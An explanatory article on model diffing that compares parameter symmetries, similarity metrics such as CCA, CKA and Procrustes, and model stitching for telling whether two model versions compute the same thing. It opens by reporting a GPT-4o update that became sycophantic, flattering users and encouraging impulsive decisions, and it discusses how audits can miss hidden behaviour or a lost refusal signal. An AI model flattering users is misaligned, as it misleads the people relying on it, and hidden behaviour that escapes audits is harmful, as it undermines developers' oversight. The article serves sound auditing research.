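# How reliably can we tell whether two versions of an AI model compute the same thing?

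## What would it mean for two versions to compute the same thing?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed afterwards. In a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, the function takes in text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment (token) that could come next. The calculation runs through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, which change with the input.

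Developers rarely leave a trained model unchanged. They fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually on less data and toward a narrower aim such as politeness or better code. Each saved state of the weights along the way is a version, or checkpoint. Model diffing means comparing two versions to find out what changed inside. Its tools include similarity metrics, which reduce two sets of activations to one similarity score, and crosscoders, which learn a shared list of features for both models and mark those that belong to only one. How reliable these tools are depends on what they should detect, and "computing the same thing" can mean at least four things.

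### An update that passed its checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where the developer needed to know what had changed between versions. On April 25, 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

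The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Scores on OpenAI's standard test sets were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the new version on the basis of the test scores and user feedback. Three days after the rollout finished, OpenAI began restoring the old version.

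Programmers compare two versions of a program with a "diff", a tool that lists the lines that differ. In the example given by Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a reviewer can read the 50 changed lines and skip the million unchanged ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of doing this for neural networks to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group under Chris Olah, in 2018. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) gave an early public description in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a post he wrote after long exchanges with Olah. He describes model diffing as comparing models systematically and stating the differences in terms of high-level concepts.

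Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that a diff could have caught the problem with the GPT-4o update, though they label this hypothetical. Their own experiments used much smaller open models, and nobody has yet shown the method working on that update.

The analogy with software also has a weak spot. A software diff is complete, and a programmer can read it. Anyone who holds two versions of a model can subtract one set of weights from the other just as easily, but the result is a list of perhaps billions of small numbers with no meaning attached. A useful diff has to describe the change in some other terms, and there are several to choose from. Working from the outputs inwards, someone who calls two versions "the same" might be claiming any of these:

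- They give the same output on every possible input.
- They give the same output on the inputs that somebody tested.
- They have the same internal representation: their activations match, apart from a harmless change of coordinates.
- They use the same algorithm, the same steps from question to answer.

### Different weights, same function

A toy network is enough to show why the list leaves out "they have the same weights". The network takes in one number, $x$, and has two neurons. Each neuron multiplies $x$ by a weight, adds a constant (its bias), and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This last step is the ReLU, a very common ingredient of neural networks. The network then multiplies each neuron's activation by an outgoing weight and adds up the results. Here are two versions:

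$$\text{A:}\quad 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2)$$

$$\text{B:}\quad -1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2) + 0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x)$$

| | Neuron 1 (weight in, bias, weight out) | Neuron 2 (weight in, bias, weight out) |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1, 0, 3 | 2, −2, −1 |
| Version B | 2, −2, −1 | 10, 0, 0.3 |

All six numbers differ between the two versions. When $x = 3$, version A has activations (3, 4) and output 9 − 4 = 5, while version B has activations (4, 30) and output −4 + 9 = 5. The outputs agree for every other $x$ too, because B is A with its neurons swapped and one of them rescaled. Swapping neurons only changes the order in which their contributions are added. Rescaling doesn't change the output either, because multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 cancels that.

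The same holds for wider layers. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the compact form. Write the network as $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the incoming and outgoing weights and $\sigma$ is the ReLU. For any matrix $P$ that reorders the neurons,

$$(W_2P^{\top})\,\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

Parameter symmetries are changes to a model's weights that don't change the function it computes. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts $d!$ equivalent orderings for a layer of $d$ neurons, plus one free scaling factor for each neuron. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings.

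Neuron swaps matter most when comparing models trained separately. A fine-tuned version starts from its parent's weights and moves away in small steps, so its neurons are unlikely to end up shuffled. Even so, a large difference in weights can leave the model's function unchanged, and a small one can change it a lot.

### Same answers on the test, different answers elsewhere

We can add a third neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1000)$, to version A with an outgoing weight of 0, so A still computes what it did before. Version C is a copy of A with that weight changed from 0 to 100. A and C give the same output in tests on all 1,001 whole numbers from 0 to 1000, but at $x = 1001$, A gives 1003 and C gives 1103.

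Ordinary training also produces differences like this one, which somebody planted on purpose. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-neuron networks on XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, which has only four cases. Training from random starting weights produced six distinct networks in two families. All six solve the task, but the two families give different outputs on inputs other than the four cases, so they compute different functions.

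Two versions can agree on every tested input and still differ on others. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines the strictest kind of symmetry as one that preserves the output on all data, and weaker kinds as preserving it only on a subset or on a particular distribution.

More testing can rule out more differences between two versions, but not all of them. For any finite list of test inputs, there is another function that agrees on the whole list and differs on some other input. Testing every input is possible only when the input space is small, and a language model's is far too large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts that are just ten tokens long.

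Random testing can bound how often two versions disagree. If a tester draws a million prompts at random from real use and finds no disagreement, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below three in a million. In a service that answers a billion prompts a day, there could still be up to 3,000 disagreements a day. The bound also holds only for prompts like the sampled ones, so it doesn't protect against someone who knows a prompt that triggers a disagreement and enters it deliberately. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, a model can even contain hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find.

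Proof is the one alternative to testing. Algebra showed that A and B agree on every input, without any testing. Theiss and colleagues give a general criterion, checkable from the weights alone, for whether these symmetries connect two networks with one hidden layer. The criterion does not cover modern language models, which have dozens of layers and many other components.

### The same representation, up to a change of coordinates

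If outputs can't settle whether two versions compute the same thing, one might compare their activations. Version A's activations are (3, 4) and version B's are (4, 30), but they differ only because B lists its neurons in another order and measures one of them in a unit a tenth the size. A difference like this, in how the same values are written down, is "a harmless change of coordinates".

Researchers have to decide which changes count as harmless. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) list six families of transformations that are commonly treated this way. The strictest allows only reordering the neurons. Others allow rotations, or stretching everything by the same factor, and the broadest allows any invertible linear map plus a shift. The argument for allowing any invertible linear map is that the next layer could undo it, so no information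 is lost. But if the layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, this makes practically any two sets of activations count as equivalent. Even the toy example depends on this choice. Version B stretches one neuron and not the other, so someone who allows only rotations and uniform stretching would call A and B different.

Two versions can have the same representation but compute different functions, as versions A and C show. Their three neurons have identical activations on every input, including 1001, because the change is in an outgoing weight, downstream of the neurons. Klabunde and colleagues say that, in general, if two models differ in their outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference.

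Two networks can also produce the same outputs while their hidden activations differ by more than a swap or a stretch. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved this for two-layer linear networks, which have no ReLU and multiply the input by $W_1$ and then by $W_2$. Inserting an invertible matrix $Q$ and its inverse between the layers changes the hidden activations but not the output, since $W_2Q^{-1}QW_1 = W_2W_1$. Braun, Grant and Saxe used the remaining freedom in the weights to choose a network that still solved its task but whose hidden activations, plotted as points, drew an elephant.

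Theiss and colleagues extended the result to networks with ReLUs. They found networks that compute exactly the same function even though the patterns of similarity among their activations are nearly uncorrelated. They also found networks that compute different functions but have highly correlated patterns. The mechanism is similar to version A's idle third neuron. A neuron with an outgoing weight of zero contributes to the layer's activations but doesn't affect the output. Adding a few scaled-up copies of such a neuron makes them dominate what the layer appears to represent.

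These proofs show what can happen, but the representations in trained networks may vary less. Braun and colleagues also showed that the freedom largely disappears if the weights are as small as the task permits, or if the network has to keep working when noise disturbs its weights. In those cases, the task and the data determine the representation up to a rotation or reflection.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem about language models. If two models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, their last activations before the output probabilities are the same up to an invertible linear map. The theorem requires that the models use every dimension they have, which ordinary language models easily do. It doesn't cover earlier layers.

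The theorem depends on exact agreement. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models' output probabilities can be arbitrarily close, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ), while no linear map relates their final activations. Their construction rearranges the directions that represent the possible answers and then makes both models more and more confident. As the top answer's probability approaches 1, the arrangement of the other answers stops affecting the output noticeably, but it remains in the activations. They also found dissimilar representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well. Two versions of a model in real use will at best agree approximately, so the theorem is of little use for comparing them.

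*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) avoids the problem by defining two representations as similar when they preserve the same information about the whole input. Similarity then carries over to every task that could be derived from the input. But this definition covers only the information the activations make available, and A and C use the same available information differently.

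### The same algorithm

We can check whether a list of ten numbers is exactly 1 to 10 in some order either by sorting it or by counting its entries. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built networks for this task from six hand-written methods, four that sort and two that count. They generated 100 variants of each, and all 600 networks were more than 96% accurate. A perfect sorter and a perfect counter would agree on every input, so even if two networks' outputs always match, we can't conclude that they use the same algorithm.

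Sun and Toneva then tried to detect the difference from the activations. They made altered copies of each network, changing only parts that play no role in the task, and tested whether a network resembled its own copies more than it resembled the other network. Their score is near 1 when the activations cannot separate the two methods and near 0 when they always can. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

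The approach also worked on real language models. In the task used, John and Mary go to a shop, John hands over a drink, and the model has to work out that Mary receives it. Earlier researchers had found that two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, use different internal circuits for this task. The scores within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92, and the score across them was 0.13.

Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on the level at which we describe them. Take addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that small networks learn such sums in at least two ways. "Clock" networks place the numbers around a circle and add their angles, while "Pizza" networks use the midpoint between the two points. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that both are instances of a single,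 more abstract method. Groups of neurons respond to numbers at regular spacings, about four apart in one group, and combining groups with different spacings determines the answer. Both papers can be right, because the networks differ at one level of description and match at a higher one. Sun and Toneva argue on theoretical grounds that one has to choose the level first, because a definition of sameness that ignores it has pathological consequences.

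Two models that use the same algorithm for one task may differ on everything else, and may make different errors in carrying it out.

### Which changes matter for safety

An update is meant to change the model. Before releasing it, a developer wants to know whether it changed anything that matters for safety, which is not quite the same as any of the four claims. A change matters for safety if it makes harm more likely in some foreseeable use of the model.

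That definition has to mention use, because comparing two sets of weights cannot by itself settle whether a difference is safety-relevant. A stronger tendency to agree with the user is dangerous in a chatbot that people consult about their marriages or medication, but nearly irrelevant in a program that sorts invoices. Better chemistry is the purpose of an update for a pharmaceutical laboratory, but a worry in a model open to everyone. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. The same change in the weights would therefore have mattered less a year before.

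The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it is harmful. Changing A to B altered every number in the network and was harmless. C differs from A in only one number, and whether that is harmful depends on what the output controls and who might enter 1001.

### What "reliably" means

A reliable method needs both high sensitivity and high specificity. Sensitivity is the share of important changes that it detects, and specificity is the share of harmless changes that it leaves unflagged. Either is easy to achieve alone. A method that flags any change to the weights has perfect sensitivity, because it would catch version C and every other important change, but it would also flag version B and every other harmless update. Comparing outputs on the numbers from 0 to 1000 correctly passes B but misses C.

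Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that in safety auditing a missed change is worse than a false alarm, so they accept more false alarms in their own method. That seems right, but false alarms take time to check, and important changes are rare. Suppose two versions differ in 1,000 respects and 10 of them matter. A method with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 9 of the 10, along with 99 of the 990 harmless ones, and a reviewer would find that only one flag in twelve pointed to a change that mattered. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to about 10, few enough for a reviewer to check them all, but the method would still miss one important change.

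## How do the older similarity metrics work?

Similarity metrics test whether two versions have the same internal representation, ignoring changes of coordinates that are assumed to be harmless. The metrics differ mainly in which changes they ignore.

The older metrics all start from one layer's activations in each version, recorded on the same $n$ inputs. The first version's activations go into a matrix $X$, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The second version's go into $Y$, with the inputs in the same order. The two layers can have different widths, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and by convention $p_1$ is the smaller. In a language model a row usually stands for one token, so a modest amount of text gives many rows. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, got 75,804 rows from 3,000 sentences.

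The tester then centres both matrices by subtracting each column's mean, so a neuron that is higher by the same amount on every input doesn't count as different. Finally, a formula turns $X$ and $Y$ into one number.

Versions A and B, the two toy networks that compute the same function with different weights, make a small test case. On the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, A's two neurons have activations (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 0, 2, 4), and B's have (0, 0, 2, 4) and (0, 10, 20, 30).

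### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical technique from the 1930s. It looks for a weighted sum of the first version's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that are as strongly correlated as possible over the $n$ inputs. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and continues until it has $p_1$ correlations. The usual score is their mean:

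$$\bar\rho_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}\rho_i, \qquad \rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\,Yv_i)$$

A score of 1 means that a linear formula can compute the narrower layer's activations exactly from the wider layer's. If the layers have the same width, another linear formula can do the reverse. A and B score 1 because each neuron in A has an exact multiple in B.

The CCA score stays the same if either version's activations go through an invertible linear map. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, who brought CCA to deep networks in *SVCCA* (2017), wanted this property because separately trained networks have no natural neuron-to-neuron match. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), Morcos, Raghu and Bengio added that a layer's activations typically go through a linear map and a shift before the network uses them.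 The next layer's weights could therefore undo any invertible map.

Plain CCA gives every direction equal weight, no matter how little the activations vary along it. Raghu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three layers. The first has 50 dimensions. Each of the other two has 200, of which 50 match the first layer perfectly. The remaining 150 are noise in one layer and useful information in the other, but CCA gives both layers the same correlations with the first.

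To address this, Raghu and colleagues proposed singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which drops low-variance directions from each activation matrix before running CCA. A singular value decomposition finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the next most variance, and so on. Each squared singular value is proportional to the variance along its direction, and SVCCA keeps just enough directions to account for 99% of the total. Raghu and colleagues had some evidence that the rest are mostly dispensable. In an image classifier's layer of 512 neurons, 25 well-chosen directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512.

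SVCCA is less invariant than CCA because it drops low-variance directions. Rescaling one direction can move it above or below the 99% variance cutoff, so the score is only guaranteed to stay the same when the whole layer is rotated, reflected, shifted or uniformly scaled.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction and replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|$$

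Here $h_i = Xw_i$ is the first version's half of the $i$-th matched pair, and $x_j$ is the column for neuron $j$. A matched pair gets more weight if it accounts for more of the original neurons' activity. Morcos and colleagues proposed this weighting after observing that, during training, many of the correlations between a layer and its final state were still changing long after accuracy had levelled off. This suggested that those directions were noise and that a plain mean would understate how similar two networks are.

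PWCCA computes its weights from the first version only, so swapping the two versions can change the score. Each weight is a sum of absolute values over neurons, so rotating the first version's activations can also change the score. Klabunde and colleagues list only uniform scaling and shifts as leaving it unchanged.

### Layers wider than the test set

Kornblith and colleagues proved a limitation of metrics that are invariant to every invertible linear map. Let $s$ be such a metric, and let $X$ and $Y$ be any two $n \times p$ matrices of rank $n$, which requires at least as many neurons as inputs. Then $s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)$ for every $Z$.

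The proof takes a few lines. The rows of $X$ are $n$ independent vectors in a $p$-dimensional space, and so are the rows of $Y$. Each set can be extended to a full basis of the space, and some invertible matrix $M$ always carries one basis to the other. So $XM = Y$, and therefore

$$s(X, Z) = s(XM, Z) = s(Y, Z).$$

The argument doesn't depend on where $X$ and $Y$ came from, so one could hold the activations of a trained model and the other those of a network with random weights. If a tester records the activations of a 4,096-neuron layer on 1,000 prompts, with one row per prompt, CCA will give practically any two versions the same score.

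The theorem doesn't apply when there are enough inputs, and inputs for language models are easy to get. But Kornblith and colleagues also raised an objection that holds for any number of inputs. A metric with this invariance is unaffected by how far the activations spread along each direction, and they argue that the spread carries information. Gradient descent tends to learn first along the directions with the largest spread, and networks trained from different random starts end up with similar directions of large spread. A metric unaffected by spread gives two networks that match only in these directions the same score as two that match only in the directions with the smallest spread.

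### Centered kernel alignment

Their alternative, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the inputs' relations to one another. The table $XX^{\top}$ has an entry for each pair of inputs, the dot product of their activations, and the entry is large when both inputs push the layer strongly in the same direction. CKA builds this table for each version, reads each table as one long list of numbers, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For the linear version, which most people use, this works out to

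$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Statisticians already knew the same quantity as the RV coefficient.

A second way of writing it shows how CKA relates to CCA. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, give the compact form

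$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, w_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

The $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the squared singular values of the two matrices. The term $\langle u_i, w_j\rangle^2$ is 1 if the inputs have the same arrangement along direction $i$ in one version as along direction $j$ in the other, and 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated. Removing the $\lambda$s and $\mu$s and dividing by $p_1$ gives the mean of the squared CCA correlations, so CKA is CCA weighted by variance. If the activations in both versions spread a tenth as far along one direction as along another, the direction with less spread gets one ten-thousandth of the other's weight.

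Rotating or reflecting the activations, reordering the neurons, or scaling all the activations equally leaves CKA unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to ignore rotations because rotations preserve every distance and angle between inputs, and because networks with the usual random starting weights train the same way, on average, whether or not their activations are rotated. They deliberately kept CKA sensitive to stretching some neurons more than others, because a metric that ignored both rotations and uneven stretching would ignore every invertible linear map, and the theorem would apply to it too.

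So CKA gives A and B a lower score because of a difference that has no effect on what they compute. On the inputs 0 to 3, their CKA is 0.95 rather than 1.

Kornblith and colleagues supported CKA with a matching test. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, then used each metric to try to match every layer in one network to the corresponding layer in another. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, PWCCA 11.1% and mean CCA 1.4%. This often-cited result came from convolutional networks. When they ran the test on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, every metric did reasonably well, and mean CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points they measured within a layer.

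### Procrustes distance and representational similarity analysis

Orthogonal Procrustes distance works by alignment. Each version's activations form a cloud of $n$ points, one for each input. The method rotates or reflects one cloud to fit the other as closely as it can and measures what is left over:

$$d^2 = \min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert XQ - Y\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*$$

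The last term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first centre each matrix and divide it by its Frobenius norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, so that shifts and uniform scaling also leave the distance unchanged. The squared distance then ranges from 0, for a perfect fit, to 2.

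This gives Procrustes nearly the same invariances as CKA, but it favors high-variance directions less. CKA squares the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$ before adding them, and Procrustes doesn't, so a direction with a tenth of the spread counts for a hundredth as much in Procrustes and a ten-thousandth as much in CKA. Unlike CKA, the unsquared Procrustes distance also obeys the triangle inequality, so if a model goes through three updates and each moves it by at most 0.1, the first and last versions are at most 0.3 apart.

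The tester can also restrict $Q$ to reordering neurons, so that rotations count as differences. For two checkpoints of one model, there is a case for allowing no realignment at all. CCA, CKA and Procrustes proved useful for comparing separately trained networks, but a fine-tuned model mostly keeps its parent's neurons in place. Ignoring rotations between checkpoints therefore adds little specificity, and it can hide a real change that happens to look like a rotation.

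Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came from neuroscience, where researchers needed to compare brain regions with no neurons in common. As Klabunde and colleagues describe it, Kriegeskorte and colleagues first computed the correlation between the activations for every pair of inputs. For $n$ inputs, that gives $n(n-1)/2$ numbers for each version, or 499,500 for 1,000 inputs. They then compared the two lists by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs from least to most alike.

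They chose correlations because scaling the activations, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves a correlation unchanged. Reordering the neurons has no effect either, but a rotation can change the score. If a tester measures pairs by Euclidean distance instead, rotations don't affect the score. Kang and colleagues note that adding a centring step makes RSA with Euclidean distances equivalent to CKA.

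### One lost direction, three scores

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and an update removes one direction from its activations and changes nothing else. The singular values of the activations go from (10, 1, 1) to (10, 1, 0), while the directions stay the same.

For CKA, the squared singular values are (100, 1, 1) and (100, 1, 0), and each direction overlaps only with its own counterpart:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100\cdot100 + 1\cdot1 + 1\cdot0}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{100^2+1^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{10001}{10002}} \approx 0.99995$$

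For CCA, the first two directions have correlation 1 and the third has nothing left to correlate with, so the mean is $(1+1+0)/3 = 2/3$.

For Procrustes, the matrices have squared sizes 102 and 101, and the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$ are 100, 1 and 0. After normalisation,

$$d^2 = 2 - \frac{2\cdot101}{\sqrt{102\cdot101}} \approx 0.01.$$

The table sets these scores beside those for A and B, which compute the same function.

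| Metric | A and B (harmless) | One direction lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA (1 = identical) | 1 | 0.67 |
| Linear CKA (1 = identical) | 0.95 | 0.99995 |
| Squared Procrustes, normalised (0 = identical) | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Suppose the activations moved along the lost direction when the model should refuse a request. The layers above no longer receive that signal unless it also travels by another route, so the model may start complying with requests it used to refuse. That change matters for safety, but the two versions are within 0.005% of a perfect match by linear CKA, and the harmless difference between A and B is larger by both CKA and Procrustes.

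SVCCA does even worse. Before the comparison, it keeps only enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. This removes the third direction, which holds about 1%, so the score is a perfect 1.

Mean CCA seems to do best here, but mostly because the layer is so small. In a layer with 4,096 directions, losing one would lower the mean from 1 to 0.9998. The score would fall by the same amount if the lost direction had been noise. And if the update had weakened the direction tenfold instead of removing it, giving (10, 1, 0.1), mean CCA would be exactly 1, even though the next layer would receive the refusal signal at a tenth of its former strength. The argument for ignoring linear maps was that the next layer could undo them, but it can do that only if its weights change too.

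Choosing different inputs can make a difference between the models easier to detect. A direction that responds to harmful requests will have little variance if harmful requests are rare in the test set. If the tester raises their share from 1% of the inputs to half, the variance along an on-off direction grows about 25-fold. With everything else in the example unchanged, CKA falls from 0.99995 to about 0.97. That drop would be easier to notice, but the tester would already have to suspect that the models differ in how they refuse requests. Experiments are needed to show how often these scores mislead in real networks rather than constructed examples, and Ding and colleagues found failures in both CKA and PWCCA.

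### Model stitching

Model stitching measures how differences in activations affect performance. The tester cuts both models at a chosen layer and joins the lower part of one (the front model) to the upper part of the other (the end model) with a small map, which is the only part trained. If the joined model performs as well as the original end model, the front model's activations contain what the end model needs, in a form that a simple map can translate.

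Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed an earlier proposal by Lenc and Vedaldi and defined a stitching penalty. With $f_{\le\ell}$ for the front model up to layer $\ell$, $g_{>\ell}$ for the end model above it, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss on some task, it is

$$\text{penalty} = \min_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_{>\ell}\circ s\circ f_{\le\ell}\big) - \mathcal{L}(g).$$

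The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the maps that the tester allows, such as only rotations or every linear map. Differences that these maps account for don't add to the penalty, so $\mathcal{S}$ plays the same role as a metric's invariances.

Stitching needs a map, because without one it would fail even for two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. But the map has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task itself. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by using an untrained network with random weights as the front model. With a linear map, the penalty was high, as it should be. When they instead retrained the whole upper part of the network, the test could fail to distinguish a trained front model from a random one.

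Stitching has some advantages over the similarity metrics. A drop of three percentage points in accuracy is easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.9. Stitching also ignores activations that the end model doesn't use. For example, adding 1,000 columns of random numbers to a layer lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitching map can drop them. When Bansal and colleagues stitched together image classifiers trained from different random starts, error rose by at most 3%, though the classifiers' CKA varied widely and could be as low as 0.

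The penalty also depends on which model is in front. In the lost-direction example, putting the updated version in front leaves the original's upper layers without the refusal signal, because no linear map can recreate it. If the original is in front, the map discards the extra direction and the penalty is zero, so a careful tester would run both orders. Even then, the penalty shows up only if the loss covers refusals, and it could be tiny when averaged over ordinary text, where refusals are rare.

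Like CCA, stitching can miss a change in the strength of a direction. If the update makes the refusal direction ten times weaker, a linear map can multiply it by ten and remove the penalty, even though the updated model contains no such map.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, applied the method to language models of different sizes from the same family. They trained a linear map with a shift to turn one model's activations into the other's, then measured the loss in predicting the next token. With Google's Gemma-2 models, feeding the 9-billion-parameter model's activations into the 2-billion-parameter model raised the loss from 2.52 to 2.73. In the other direction, the loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28. They found that the weaker model consistently limited the result, so a rise in loss can reflect a difference in how capable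 the models are as well as in what they compute. They trained the map to match activations rather than to lower the loss, so another map may give a lower loss.

The training goal affects how strict the comparison is. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) compare several goals. The map can learn to produce correct answers, to reproduce the end model's output probabilities, or to match its activations directly. They consider the first two potentially too forgiving, because the map may exploit quirks in the end model to get the right output. Direct matching can be too strict, because it penalises differences that the later layers ignore.

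Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small image classifiers could reach high accuracy when stitched between layers at very different depths, as long as the front model's layer was the later one. They suspect that the map between the layers produces activations that happen to lead to similar answers, rather than reproducing the ones the end model normally receives. If so, a small loss of accuracy after stitching shows that the end model can use the front model's activations, but not that the two models represent their inputs in the same way.

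## When do similarity scores mislead?

A similarity score misleads if it stays high after a change that matters, or drops after one that doesn't. Ding and colleagues looked for both errors in BERT, Google's 2018 family of language models. To judge which changes mattered, they used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as input. The probe's accuracy indicates how much of a given kind of information the layer carries.

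### Deleted components and changed seeds

The sensitivity test used the 768-neuron last layer of a BERT model. The layer's principal components (perpendicular directions ranked by variance) were deleted one after another, starting with those with the least variance. A probe had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It scored 80% on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

A deletion counted as detectable once the damaged layer was further from the original than the same layer was in a BERT trained from another random seed. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

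| Metric | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA passed the threshold, only about 23 of the 768 directions were left.

This threshold is lenient for comparing checkpoints. Two BERTs trained from different seeds are probably much further apart than a model and its fine-tuned version, so a developer could set a lower threshold and detect the damage sooner. But the developer would need to know how much harmless updates change the score.

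To test specificity, Ding and colleagues compared five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed. Layer 7 of one model should resemble layer 7 of the other more than distant layers of its own model. By PWCCA, however, every other layer of the same model was closer. CKA did better, placing layers 4 and 10 of the same model further away than the other model's layer 7. By Procrustes, layers of the same model were further away only at a gap of four or five layers. PWCCA was therefore the most sensitive to deletion but also the most affected by the seed, while CKA was the least affected by either.

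### Do the scores track behaviour?

The seed test relies on the assumption that a change of seed is harmless. Ding and colleagues checked this by measuring behaviour directly. In each set of models, they took the most accurate as a reference. They ranked the others twice, once by distance from the reference and once by the gap in accuracy, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means a larger distance always went with a larger gap in accuracy.

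| What varied | Behaviour measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth | Probe on question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Stress test on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Stress test on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
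| Seed (image classifiers) | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The HANS row is the most favorable to the metrics. It covers 100 copies of one BERT model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and differing only in the fine-tuning seed. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary sentences. HANS contains trick cases, where the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it, as with "the doctor thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the doctor". Accuracy on these cases ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

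Ding and colleagues recorded activations only on ordinary sentences, but the distances still tracked accuracy on the trick cases. Some differences between seeds therefore reflected real differences in behaviour. PWCCA, which had seemed too sensitive to seeds, tracked this accuracy best.

A correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank, so similarity scores could roughly sort a batch of models but couldn't show that any particular model would do well on HANS. The reference model was also the one with the best HANS score, and a tester can't identify that model without running HANS.

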